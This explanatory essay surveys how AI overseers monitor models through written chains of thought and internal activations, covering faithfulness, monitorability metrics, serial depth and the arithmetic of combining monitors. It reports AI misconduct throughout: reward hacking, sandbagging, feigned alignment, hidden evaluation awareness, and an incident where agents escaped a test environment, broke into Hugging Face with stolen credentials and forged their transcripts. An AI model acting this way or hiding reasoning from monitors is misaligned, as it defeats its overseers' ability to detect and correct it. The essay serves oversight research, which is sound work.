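# Monitoring a model's internal computation when its written reasoning cannot be trusted

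## Written reasoning, activations and two ways to monitor a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers now train these models to write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. The CoT has become a main source of evidence about what a model is doing. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads it and flags signs of cheating or sabotage. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run AI monitors, according to the note *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

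The chain of thought is an output of the model's computation, but most of that computation never appears in it. To produce each word, the model computes vectors of numbers called activations. Researchers increasingly try to read these directly, as a second source of evidence for cases where the chain of thought leaves out something important.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In most layers, an attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector at one token can include information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron then processes each position separately. The vectors that leave each layer are called activations. After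 the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This computation, from tokens to probabilities, is called a forward pass. The software then draws one token using these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a formula:

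Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Sₖ is the text so far, M is one forward pass, and ⊕ means "append". Only the text passes from one round to the next. The software also keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache, but only to save time, since the model could recompute them all from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to a whiteboard each time. Such a person would write down what the next round needs rather than everything they had thought, and they might use a private shorthand.

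### What has to pass through the text

Within a forward pass, information moves up the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down the layers. It can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through the written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, concludes that reasoning with more consecutive steps than one pass can hold must go through the text at some point.

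Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind measure that limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a token. To calculate it, they break a forward pass into elementary operations on at most two numbers each and count the operations in the longest unbroken chain. Operations that run in parallel add no depth. Summing 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of only 10, because the numbers can be added in pairs at the same time, then the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

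For a transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so the number of layers matters far more than the length of the text. For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight Google models, the upper bound on depth is 4,490 steps for the version with about 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so a model 27 times as large gets about 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps for the larger version. However, these bounds count arithmetic steps, which can't be converted into a number of reasoning steps.

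*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, uses a related measure and finds that depth closely follows layer count across open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the company's frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4. Depth would no longer follow layer count so closely in designs that feed activations back into the model in place of tokens, because the hidden chain of computation could then continue from one token to the next.

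A model's depth limits how much serial work it can do without writing tokens, but it does not guarantee that anyone can read those tokens. The Redwood measure counts a token as interpretable even if later training has made the text garbled. The reason to expect readable text is that models first learn from human writing, and Korbak and colleagues argue that they therefore tend to use words roughly as people do.

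A model can do a lot of computation in a single pass. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Part of the network looked up the rough size of the sum, as if adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", while other parts worked on the exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Unverbalized reasoning is computation that affects behaviour without appearing in the chain of thought. A model's no-CoT capability is the difficulty of the problems it can solve without written reasoning.

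Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. It has to on hard tasks (necessity), and it may still tend to on easier ones (propensity), though training can change that tendency.

Even when a model needs written reasoning to do a task, it may not need to write down the factor that a monitor cares about. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult thyroid cases to diagnose. They kept the cases in which a model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, then compared how often the model reached it with and without a given fact about the patient in the prompt. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, but the chains of thought almost never mentioned its influence. They suggest that the model may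 need the text for one part of the work, such as converting laboratory values, and can still use another fact within a single pass.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers differ on what it requires. Barez and colleagues require the written steps to be both sound and true to the model's decision process. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, require that the activations encode the content of a step and that this encoding help cause the output.

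Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell, from the available evidence, what a model is doing and whether it is misbehaving. It depends on both the model and the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as the monitor's ability to predict "a specified property of an agent's actions" and states that the written reasoning need not be faithful for the monitor to succeed.

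A trace can leave out the cause of an answer and still reveal that the model didn't reach it honestly. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives a toy example in which a model faces a problem it cannot solve, along with a planted clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model never mentions the clue in its trace. It claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The trace gives a false account of where the numbers came from, but no reader would mistake it for honest work on the problem.

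METR tested the same idea on real traces. It gave three models mathematics questions that each had failed in all ten attempts, together with one of 131 clues, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then read the question, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the solver had cheated. It flagged 99.3% of the traces that relied on a clue and 3.8% of those that did not. It still flagged 99% when the clues were simple enough to use without any written reasoning, even though those traces often failed to acknowledge the clue. METR cautions that it had to prompt the models heavily to make them use the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often.

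A monitor may also be unable to use reasoning that is faithful. Guan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model whose faithful reasoning contains everything the monitor needs but is written in French, which the monitor can't process.

Outside thought experiments, it is hard to prove that a trace was accurate, but Li and colleagues show that a monitor can do badly even with full information. They asked open-weight models to find security flaws in code, then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer. In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program overflow its buffer. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. Across 59 test cases from one model, the jury gave the right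 grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Li and colleagues present the overflow case as a monitoring error and do not claim that the trace was faithful.

People misread traces as well. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 participants the reasoning of two models on simple arithmetic problems and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. A sentence counted as an influence if the later sentence changed when the earlier one was deleted and the model continued writing from there. Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one problem, about a man running 60-metre sprints, the sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Deleting the earlier sentence that gave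 the distance made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the question. The experiment tested how readers reconstruct a process, which is harder than spotting misconduct, so it bears more on faithfulness than on monitorability.

### Black-box and white-box monitoring

A black-box monitor reads only what a model writes and does, while a white-box monitor reads the model's activations. Guan and colleagues compare three black-box monitors, one that reads only the chain of thought, one that reads only the actions and final answer, and one that reads everything.

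Li and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers, from closest to the computation to furthest from it: the activations, the raw reasoning trace, a processed version of the trace (such as the summaries some companies release in its place), and the explanation shown to users. Each step away from the activations can lose information or add distortions. A summary may drop the hesitations and corrections in the raw trace, for example. Fewer people have access to the tiers closer to the computation. Anyone can read a published explanation, but reading activations requires control of the running model, which for a closed model is limited to the developer and anyone the developer gives access.

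Monitoring happens while a model works, whereas an audit is an investigation of a model before its release or after an incident. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses "oversight" for all detection of undesired behaviour or properties, and treats the investigation of incidents as a third activity beside auditing and monitoring. The difference between auditing and monitoring matters for any tool that reads activations. An auditor can spend hours on one suspicious transcript and check a strange reading against other evidence, but a monitor has to judge activity as it arrives, using little enough computation to run on all of it.

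### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Most monitors give each case a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which the monitor flags a case. The true-positive rate is the share of misconduct cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen case of misconduct gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

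AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a deployed monitor has to use one. When misconduct is rare, whether the monitor is usable depends on its false-positive rate at that threshold. If a monitor with the error rates of METR's detector were run on a million transcripts, 100 of which contained misconduct, it would catch 99 of them and raise about 38,000 false alarms.

Accuracy hides this, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99% of the same transcripts. Guan and colleagues instead multiply the true-positive rate by the true-negative rate, which is the share of cases without misconduct that the monitor doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.25, however common misconduct is.

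An internal monitor's high score also needs to be compared with a text monitor's score. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that detect a property from activations, to identify whether a trace contained particular reasoning steps. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers given only the text did about as well.

### Two senses of mechanistic interpretability

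Much of the research on activations is called mechanistic interpretability, a term whose meaning has drifted. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces it to Chris Olah, who used it in 2020 to distinguish the study of a network's inner circuits from methods that highlight which pixels of an image mattered. In the strict sense, it means reverse-engineering the network's computation, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. A standard example is the induction head, a mechanism that helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B". Some attention components locate an earlier "A", and others attend to whatever came after it.

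*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. It contrasts this with concept-based work, which starts with a human concept, such as deception, and searches the network for something that corresponds to it. Probes are concept-based. They find activations that correlate with the concept, but the correlation does not show that the model uses those activations.

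Researchers disagree about whether concept-based work counts as mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) excludes it by reserving the term for falsifiable explanations of the causal process inside the network. Common usage is broader. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports that probing is older than mechanistic interpretability but that researchers now often class it as a mechanistic method. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that many recent papers apply the term to any inspection of a model's internals. White-box monitoring includes work in both senses, from circuits that researchers have traced from input to output to probes that raise an alarm even if nobody can say how the model arrived at the state they detect.

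## The case for relying on written reasoning and protecting it

The best-known defence of reading the chain of thought is the July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, who describe readable reasoning as a valuable opportunity that developers could easily lose. As part of the case, Korbak recalls in a talk on the paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that ten years earlier researchers expected capable agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors, which would have let overseers judge them only by their behaviour. Developers instead ended up with models that reason in language before they act.

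The written reasoning is useful as evidence because of how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If developers score only the final answer, training can teach a model to keep signs of misconduct out of its answers without directly pushing it to remove them from its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which the reasoning revealed a model's misconduct, with lines such as "Let's hack". Reasoning has also revealed that some models only pretended to share their developers' goals, that some tests were broken, and that models had recognised some tests as tests.

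### Two reasons to expect useful text

When a task is too hard for a single forward pass, a transformer has to use the text it writes as working memory. Korbak and colleagues think causing many of the most severe harms is this hard, because it involves planning ahead and avoiding detection. In a 2026 incident reported by Fortune (2026), two OpenAI models escaped a test environment through an unknown vulnerability, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An intrusion like that takes many steps, each depending on the last. However, Korbak and colleagues concede that written reasoning can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning at all.

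Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done silently. A model might stop doing this if it learns that someone reads its traces, but in early 2026 the habit looked robust. OpenAI measured CoT controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought contains. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of traces 10,000 characters long. A model that cannot shape its reasoning on request will probably struggle to disguise it. This evidence has since weakened, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information.

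### The necessity argument

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind turned the point about hard tasks into a testable claim in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They start from experiments that had made written reasoning look untrustworthy. In a typical experiment, researchers added a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The model could do this without writing any reasoning, so the text may have been a rationalisation of an answer it had already computed.

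That explanation fails when the model cannot reach the answer without its chain of thought. The model then has no finished answer to rationalise and has to do some of its real working in the text. To escape a monitor, it would have to disguise the same text it is using to think. Emmons and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought can be monitored when the model needs it to reach the answer.

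One of their tests checked whether a model could hide its reasoning about a given topic. Bürger and colleagues describe the monitorability they measured as perfect or nearly perfect. METR points out that the Google researchers prompted models to reason in their ordinary output instead of studying the traces of reasoning models. Training rewards informative output, so this text could look more faithful than a real trace would.

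METR found much the same in reasoning models, using its planted clues. It first asked each model what answer a clue pointed to, without letting it reason in writing. If the model was right at most 1% of the time, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought. Among 21,272 traces with these complex clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient, because a trace that shows the steps passes even if it gives a false source for the numbers.

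METR expects simple behaviours to escape notice, such as flattering a user or letting a protected characteristic affect a résumé review. It suggests making misconduct harder. For example, a model may be able to lie within one forward pass, but if overseers question two copies separately, the copies have to settle on the same lie.

### Failures where the reasoning was necessary

In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues replied that "necessary" covers too many different situations. They distinguished four levels of necessity and illustrated them with reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task by exploiting its grader.

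| Level | What the model needs the text for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | An easy coding task, with a cheat as simple as hard-coding the expected test results |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | A task so hard that the model must reason before it finds it cannot succeed honestly, with the same simple cheat |
| 2 | Processing the monitored factor, perhaps mixed in with other work | The possibility of cheating colours the model's reasoning, but no forward pass deals specifically with it |
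| 3 | A long run of consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the factor | An elaborate cheat that needs a plan of its own |

Their experiments compare the rate of correct answers with a fact in the prompt (p₁) and without it (p₀). The fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced. They then took the share of correct traces that present the fact as influential, divided it by R and capped the result at 1. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with the fact and 45% without it. R is then 0.25, and if only 5% of the correct traces acknowledge the fact's influence, the score is 0.2.

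The four models tested were open-weight and had at most 31 billion parameters. They diagnosed the thyroid cases, chose among 48 other diagnoses, and guessed an Olympic athlete's sport from details such as height and host city. In the thyroid cases, Qwen3-8B scored close to zero for the patient's sex and for an entry called "query on thyroxine", which influenced at least 24% of the correct answers. Sex and age also scored well below 1 on the wider set of diagnoses. The shortfall on the Olympic task was not statistically significant.

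Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the model had used the patient's sex only at the end, within a single pass. They took traces that the model had written without this fact, froze the text and the stored activations, and put the fact back into the prompt. Then they forced an answer at the point where the model had settled on one. If the model had used sex only at the end, this should have reproduced the fact's full effect, but it reproduced only about 7% of it, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must have passed through the reasoning without being stated in the text. The model may have applied different normal ranges for men and women to the laboratory values without saying so.

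These results narrow the necessity argument more than they refute it. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested level 3, where Bürger's group expects the text to become monitorable if the run of passes is long enough. A detailed plan for sabotage would probably belong at that level, but a subtle bias might not. The experiments used only harmless behaviour, so they do not show which level real misconduct reaches.

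### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Bürger and colleagues adapted their score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, the December 2025 paper in which OpenAI described its own test suite. The suite has three kinds of test. In intervention tests, researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. In process tests, the monitor has to determine how the model worked, such as whether it applied a certain theorem. Outcome tests are about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

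OpenAI's overall score, g-mean², includes the true-negative rate, but Bürger and colleagues had to leave that rate out because their experiments cannot establish that a fact had no influence. A model that described every fact as influential would therefore score perfectly under their version.

Intervention tests are also sensitive to noise. OpenAI samples 30 answers with the change and 30 without it. Even when the change has no effect, about half of the measured effects are above zero by chance, and a monitor would then lose points for missing an influence that never existed. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct for this by using 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is large enough to count and scoring the monitor on the rest.

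The correction changed one worrying result, from a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Monitorability had appeared to fall late in a model's training because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, which left the monitor little to detect. With the new filter, so few cases qualify after about 600 training steps that OpenAI no longer reports a score for those later steps.

### Omission and concealment

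A related argument is that researchers have overstated how unfaithful written reasoning is. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* observes that researchers can't compare a trace with the model's actual reasoning, because they don't know what that reasoning was. They instead test whether the answer depends on anything besides the text, which is easier. People also leave out many influences when they explain a decision, and we don't usually call that deceit.

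Some studies insert errors into a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes to match. The post compares this to asking someone what language most people in Paris speak, then taking control of their voice to make them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. If they regain control in time to answer "French", the experimenter counts them as unfaithful.

The post also holds written reasoning to the same standard as other ways of understanding a model. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers must interpret these features from examples, whereas a chain of thought is already in a language people can read. Altering a feature, like altering a chain of thought, may not change the output as expected.

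Guessing can also inflate the results of hint tests. METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 multiple-choice questions without hints. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. In a hint experiment, those 16 could have counted as unfaithful uses of a hint, even though the model had not used one.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A model's computation runs in parallel across many components, so any short account of it must leave things out. On three small open-weight models, the standard test labelled at least 80% of hint-influenced traces unfaithful. They then measured the chance that at least one of 16 sampled traces would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance reached almost 90% for one model and stayed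 below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference.

This is weaker support than it looks, because a monitor normally gets only one trace. If a model mentioned a hint in only 13% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be about 89%. They also found that an unmentioned hint can still change the answer by changing what the model writes. That finding is more useful for monitoring, because the text may then contain some sign of the hint.

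Whether a model omits an influence or conceals it matters for judging whether the model is dishonest, but a monitor that reads only the written reasoning misses the influence either way. The influences in the thyroid experiments were not trivial, since Bürger and colleagues kept only those that raised the rate of correct answers by more than eight percentage points. They acknowledge that treating such a factor as key is an assumption.

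### Keeping the text readable

Korbak and colleagues name several ways to lose readable reasoning. Heavier reinforcement learning could let the text drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding short or inoffensive reasoning could teach a model to leave out what it is really doing. Also, if developers use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, the cheating that survives may be the kind that leaves no sign in the text.

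The view's main recommendation is therefore to avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. It also declines to recommend publishing raw traces, because public scrutiny could push companies to sanitise them. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the text. Korbak and colleagues accept, however, that supervising the reasoning might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

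They also ask developers to publish monitorability results and use them in decisions, for example by returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training. OpenAI has said it will report results for future frontier reasoning models as long as CoT monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy, and it has added results to the documentation of four older models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, which cover how natural and faithful the written reasoning is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much reading the reasoning helps them. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports all four.

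Architecture also matters, because a model that passes activations from one step to the next would not need to write out its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum prefers designs that require written reasoning until other methods give similar insight. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models and have outsiders verify the figures. The reports would also cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

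Such figures depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a model that refines its text over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that it has 28.6 times the depth of a comparable Gemma model if people cannot interpret its intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues try to settle what counts as readable before training begins. They count text as readable only if the model first learned to produce it from material humans can understand, and developers have not since added invented tokens or turned the words into a code for activations.

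On this view, internal tools supplement chain-of-thought monitoring. Korbak and colleagues suggest using them to check a text monitor, by seeing whether the tokens it relies on also stand out in the activations, but they think reliable oversight through interpretability still needs research breakthroughs. The Frontier Model Forum likewise judged in January 2026 that these tools did not yet match the chain of thought, but said they might one day surpass it. By September, after testing Astra, OpenAI was stressing the need for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

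## The case for internal inspection as a second line of monitoring

Few people who want to protect written reasoning object to reading activations as well. Korbak and colleagues themselves recommend CoT monitoring as an addition to other safety methods. Supporters of internal inspection differ from them mainly in urgency. They expect the text to keep losing value as evidence, and they want a second source ready before it does. Their argument runs roughly like this:

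1. Written reasoning is informative because of properties that today's models happen to have, and those properties are eroding.
2. Activations carry the information that drives a model's behaviour, whether or not the model writes it down.
3. Tools for reading activations take years to become reliable.
4. A second monitor helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.

So developers should work on internal monitors now, while text monitors still catch most problems.

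### What current oversight rests on

The fullest evidence of erosion comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are not guaranteed to last. One is readable reasoning. Another is that models have limited ability to recognise tests and behave better during them. A third is that AI systems store memories and exchange messages in text. Future systems might store memories as vectors, or keep updating their weights between sessions, in which case an auditor's findings could go out of date while the model was in use.

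Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and rate how likely and how severe each would be before AI systems fully automate AI research. They don't claim that any one is certain, and their conclusion rests on the combined evidence. That is reasonable, but the risks are not independent, because one of them, rising capability, drives many of the others. In personal comments on the report, Jordan Taylor calls it the dominant problem.

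Taylor also describes present oversight as "pretty decent", and UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, agrees that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. But in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the models AISI had tested before release since May. Some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

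The experts disagreed on two questions that affect how much a second monitor is needed. The first was whether developers will adopt designs that reason in hidden internal states. If they do, they will lose written reasoning, today's strongest source of evidence, and internal tools will become more than a backup. The second was whether it is enough to watch what models do and block or undo suspicious actions. If it is, developers have less need to know a model's reasoning. Taylor and colleagues treat monitoring actions alone as a minimum because it is sufficient only when a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

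### What the activations contain

Activations carry unwritten information because of how a transformer works. Anything in the prompt that changes the probabilities for the next token must first change the activations, and the single token the model outputs preserves little of what it computed. In the thyroid cases that Bürger and colleagues studied, the patient's sex changed many diagnoses, so it must also have changed the activations, even though the text did not present it as an influence.

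*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool trained to turn activations into written descriptions. Anthropic researchers used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases of unverbalized evaluation awareness, in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not write this down. They checked these cases with independent methods. Anthropic also describes an internal "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from the model's output.

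A model that behaves well because it recognises a test (evaluation awareness) gives an auditor false reassurance, and its written answers may look the same whether or not it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators need deeper, white-box access for this reason.

However, information can be present in the activations without being readable. UK AISI counts human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that may not last. If more capable models come to rely on concepts that people don't share, the text and the activations could become harder to read at the same time, which would make inspection much less useful as a backup. Finding a fact in the activations also doesn't show that the model used it. The patient's sex was in the prompt, so the model could have encoded it in every case, even when it didn't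 affect the diagnosis.

Another possible backup is to train a model to confess misconduct or to be more forthcoming in general. Many of the experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed thought such training could become a central part of oversight, given enough effort. But its effects might not carry over to real use, and it still relies on the suspected model to volunteer information, which an internal monitor doesn't require.

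The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows the limits of investigating with text alone. *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post (Henry, 2026), reviews the published investigations. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had researched how to alter or delete their transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of those it evaluated contained successful forgeries, all small in scale. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Investigators therefore could not inspect the model's internal computation after the fact, because recomputing its activations requires both the tokens and the model.

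The same incident also supports the case for monitoring written reasoning. OpenAI said that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Nobody was monitoring the written reasoning at the time, and an internal monitor would not have helped either unless OpenAI had switched it on.

### Starting before the tools are needed

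In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive. He expected researchers to develop this within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

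The company's interpretability team had long aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but by December 2026 it had shifted its focus to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Lindsey argues for internal inspection partly because models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this concern "increases the urgency" of improving, evaluating and deploying white-box monitoring.

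Lindsey's other reasons would hold even if the text stayed readable. Anthropic wants to catch misaligned behaviour during training and deployment, and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. It also has to explain incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted. The decline in monitorability was therefore not the only cause of the change of priorities, though the change is evidence that Anthropic takes the decline seriously.

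The new priorities also make the timing problem less serious, because a tool that exposes some hidden misconduct can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for instance, used their tool to help diagnose safety-relevant behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

Taylor and colleagues call white-box methods "a promising backstop" but say they are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but they use more advanced methods only experimentally, in audits. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways to govern models while they run, classes activation monitoring as research-stage and found no vendor selling it to customers through an API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

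The AISI report recommends that developers invest in emerging techniques as fallbacks while preserving the evidence they have and tracking how it changes. Tracking matters because, as UK AISI warns, some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, and a developer that waits for clear proof of failure may start work on fallbacks too late. Starting early also lets researchers check some internal readings against the written reasoning while models still write much of it down. This becomes harder as the text degrades.

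Commercial interest is growing too. OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with the interpretability start-up Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The talks indicate that OpenAI values the research, but not that it sees internal monitoring as a replacement for monitoring the chain of thought.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

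Suppose a text monitor and an internal monitor each miss 30% of misconduct. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, so adding the internal monitor raises the share caught from 70% to 91%. Even a mediocre second monitor would therefore be well worth adding.

But monitors that look at the same model may well miss the same cases. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when both monitors miss exactly the same cases. Then:

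P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

If each monitor misses 30% of misconduct cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%, of cases. That is more than twice the 9% expected if their misses were independent. The internal monitor therefore catches 10.5 of the 30 percentage points that the text monitor misses, or 35% of them. It catches 70% of all misconduct, but the text monitor also catches most of those cases.

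When both monitors have the same miss rate m, the internal monitor's catch rate on the text monitor's misses simplifies to (1 − m)(1 − ρ). For a miss rate of 30%:

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | Share of the text monitor's misses that the internal monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 24.75% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

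The monitors' misses can be correlated even if the monitors have no flaw in common, because some misconduct is harder to detect by any method. Suppose half of all misconduct is blatant and each monitor misses 5% of it, while the other half is subtle and each misses 55%. Suppose also that the misses are independent within each half. Each monitor's overall miss rate is again 30%, but both miss about 15% of cases, and the correlation is about 0.3.

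An internal monitor's failures may be less correlated with a text monitor's. Li and colleagues describe text oversight as a chain with two links, each with its own limits. The first runs from the computation to the written trace, and the second from the trace to the monitor. If the first link fails because the model never wrote down the relevant reasoning, an internal monitor may still find it. An internal monitor may also help when the text monitor misreads a trace, unless the same kind of language model interprets the activations and makes the same mistake.

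Both monitors could miss some problems. Taylor notes that flaws are usually much harder to catch when the model lacks introspective awareness of them. One example is an isolated backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Until the trigger appears, the text and activations may contain nothing suspicious.

### The cost in false alarms

A backup monitor has to be able to raise an alarm by itself, so the pair flags a case whenever either monitor does. If f₁ and f₂ are the false-positive rates, the combined rate is:

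f₁ + f₂ − P(both raise a false alarm)

Two monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of innocent cases will together flag 1.99% if their false alarms are independent.

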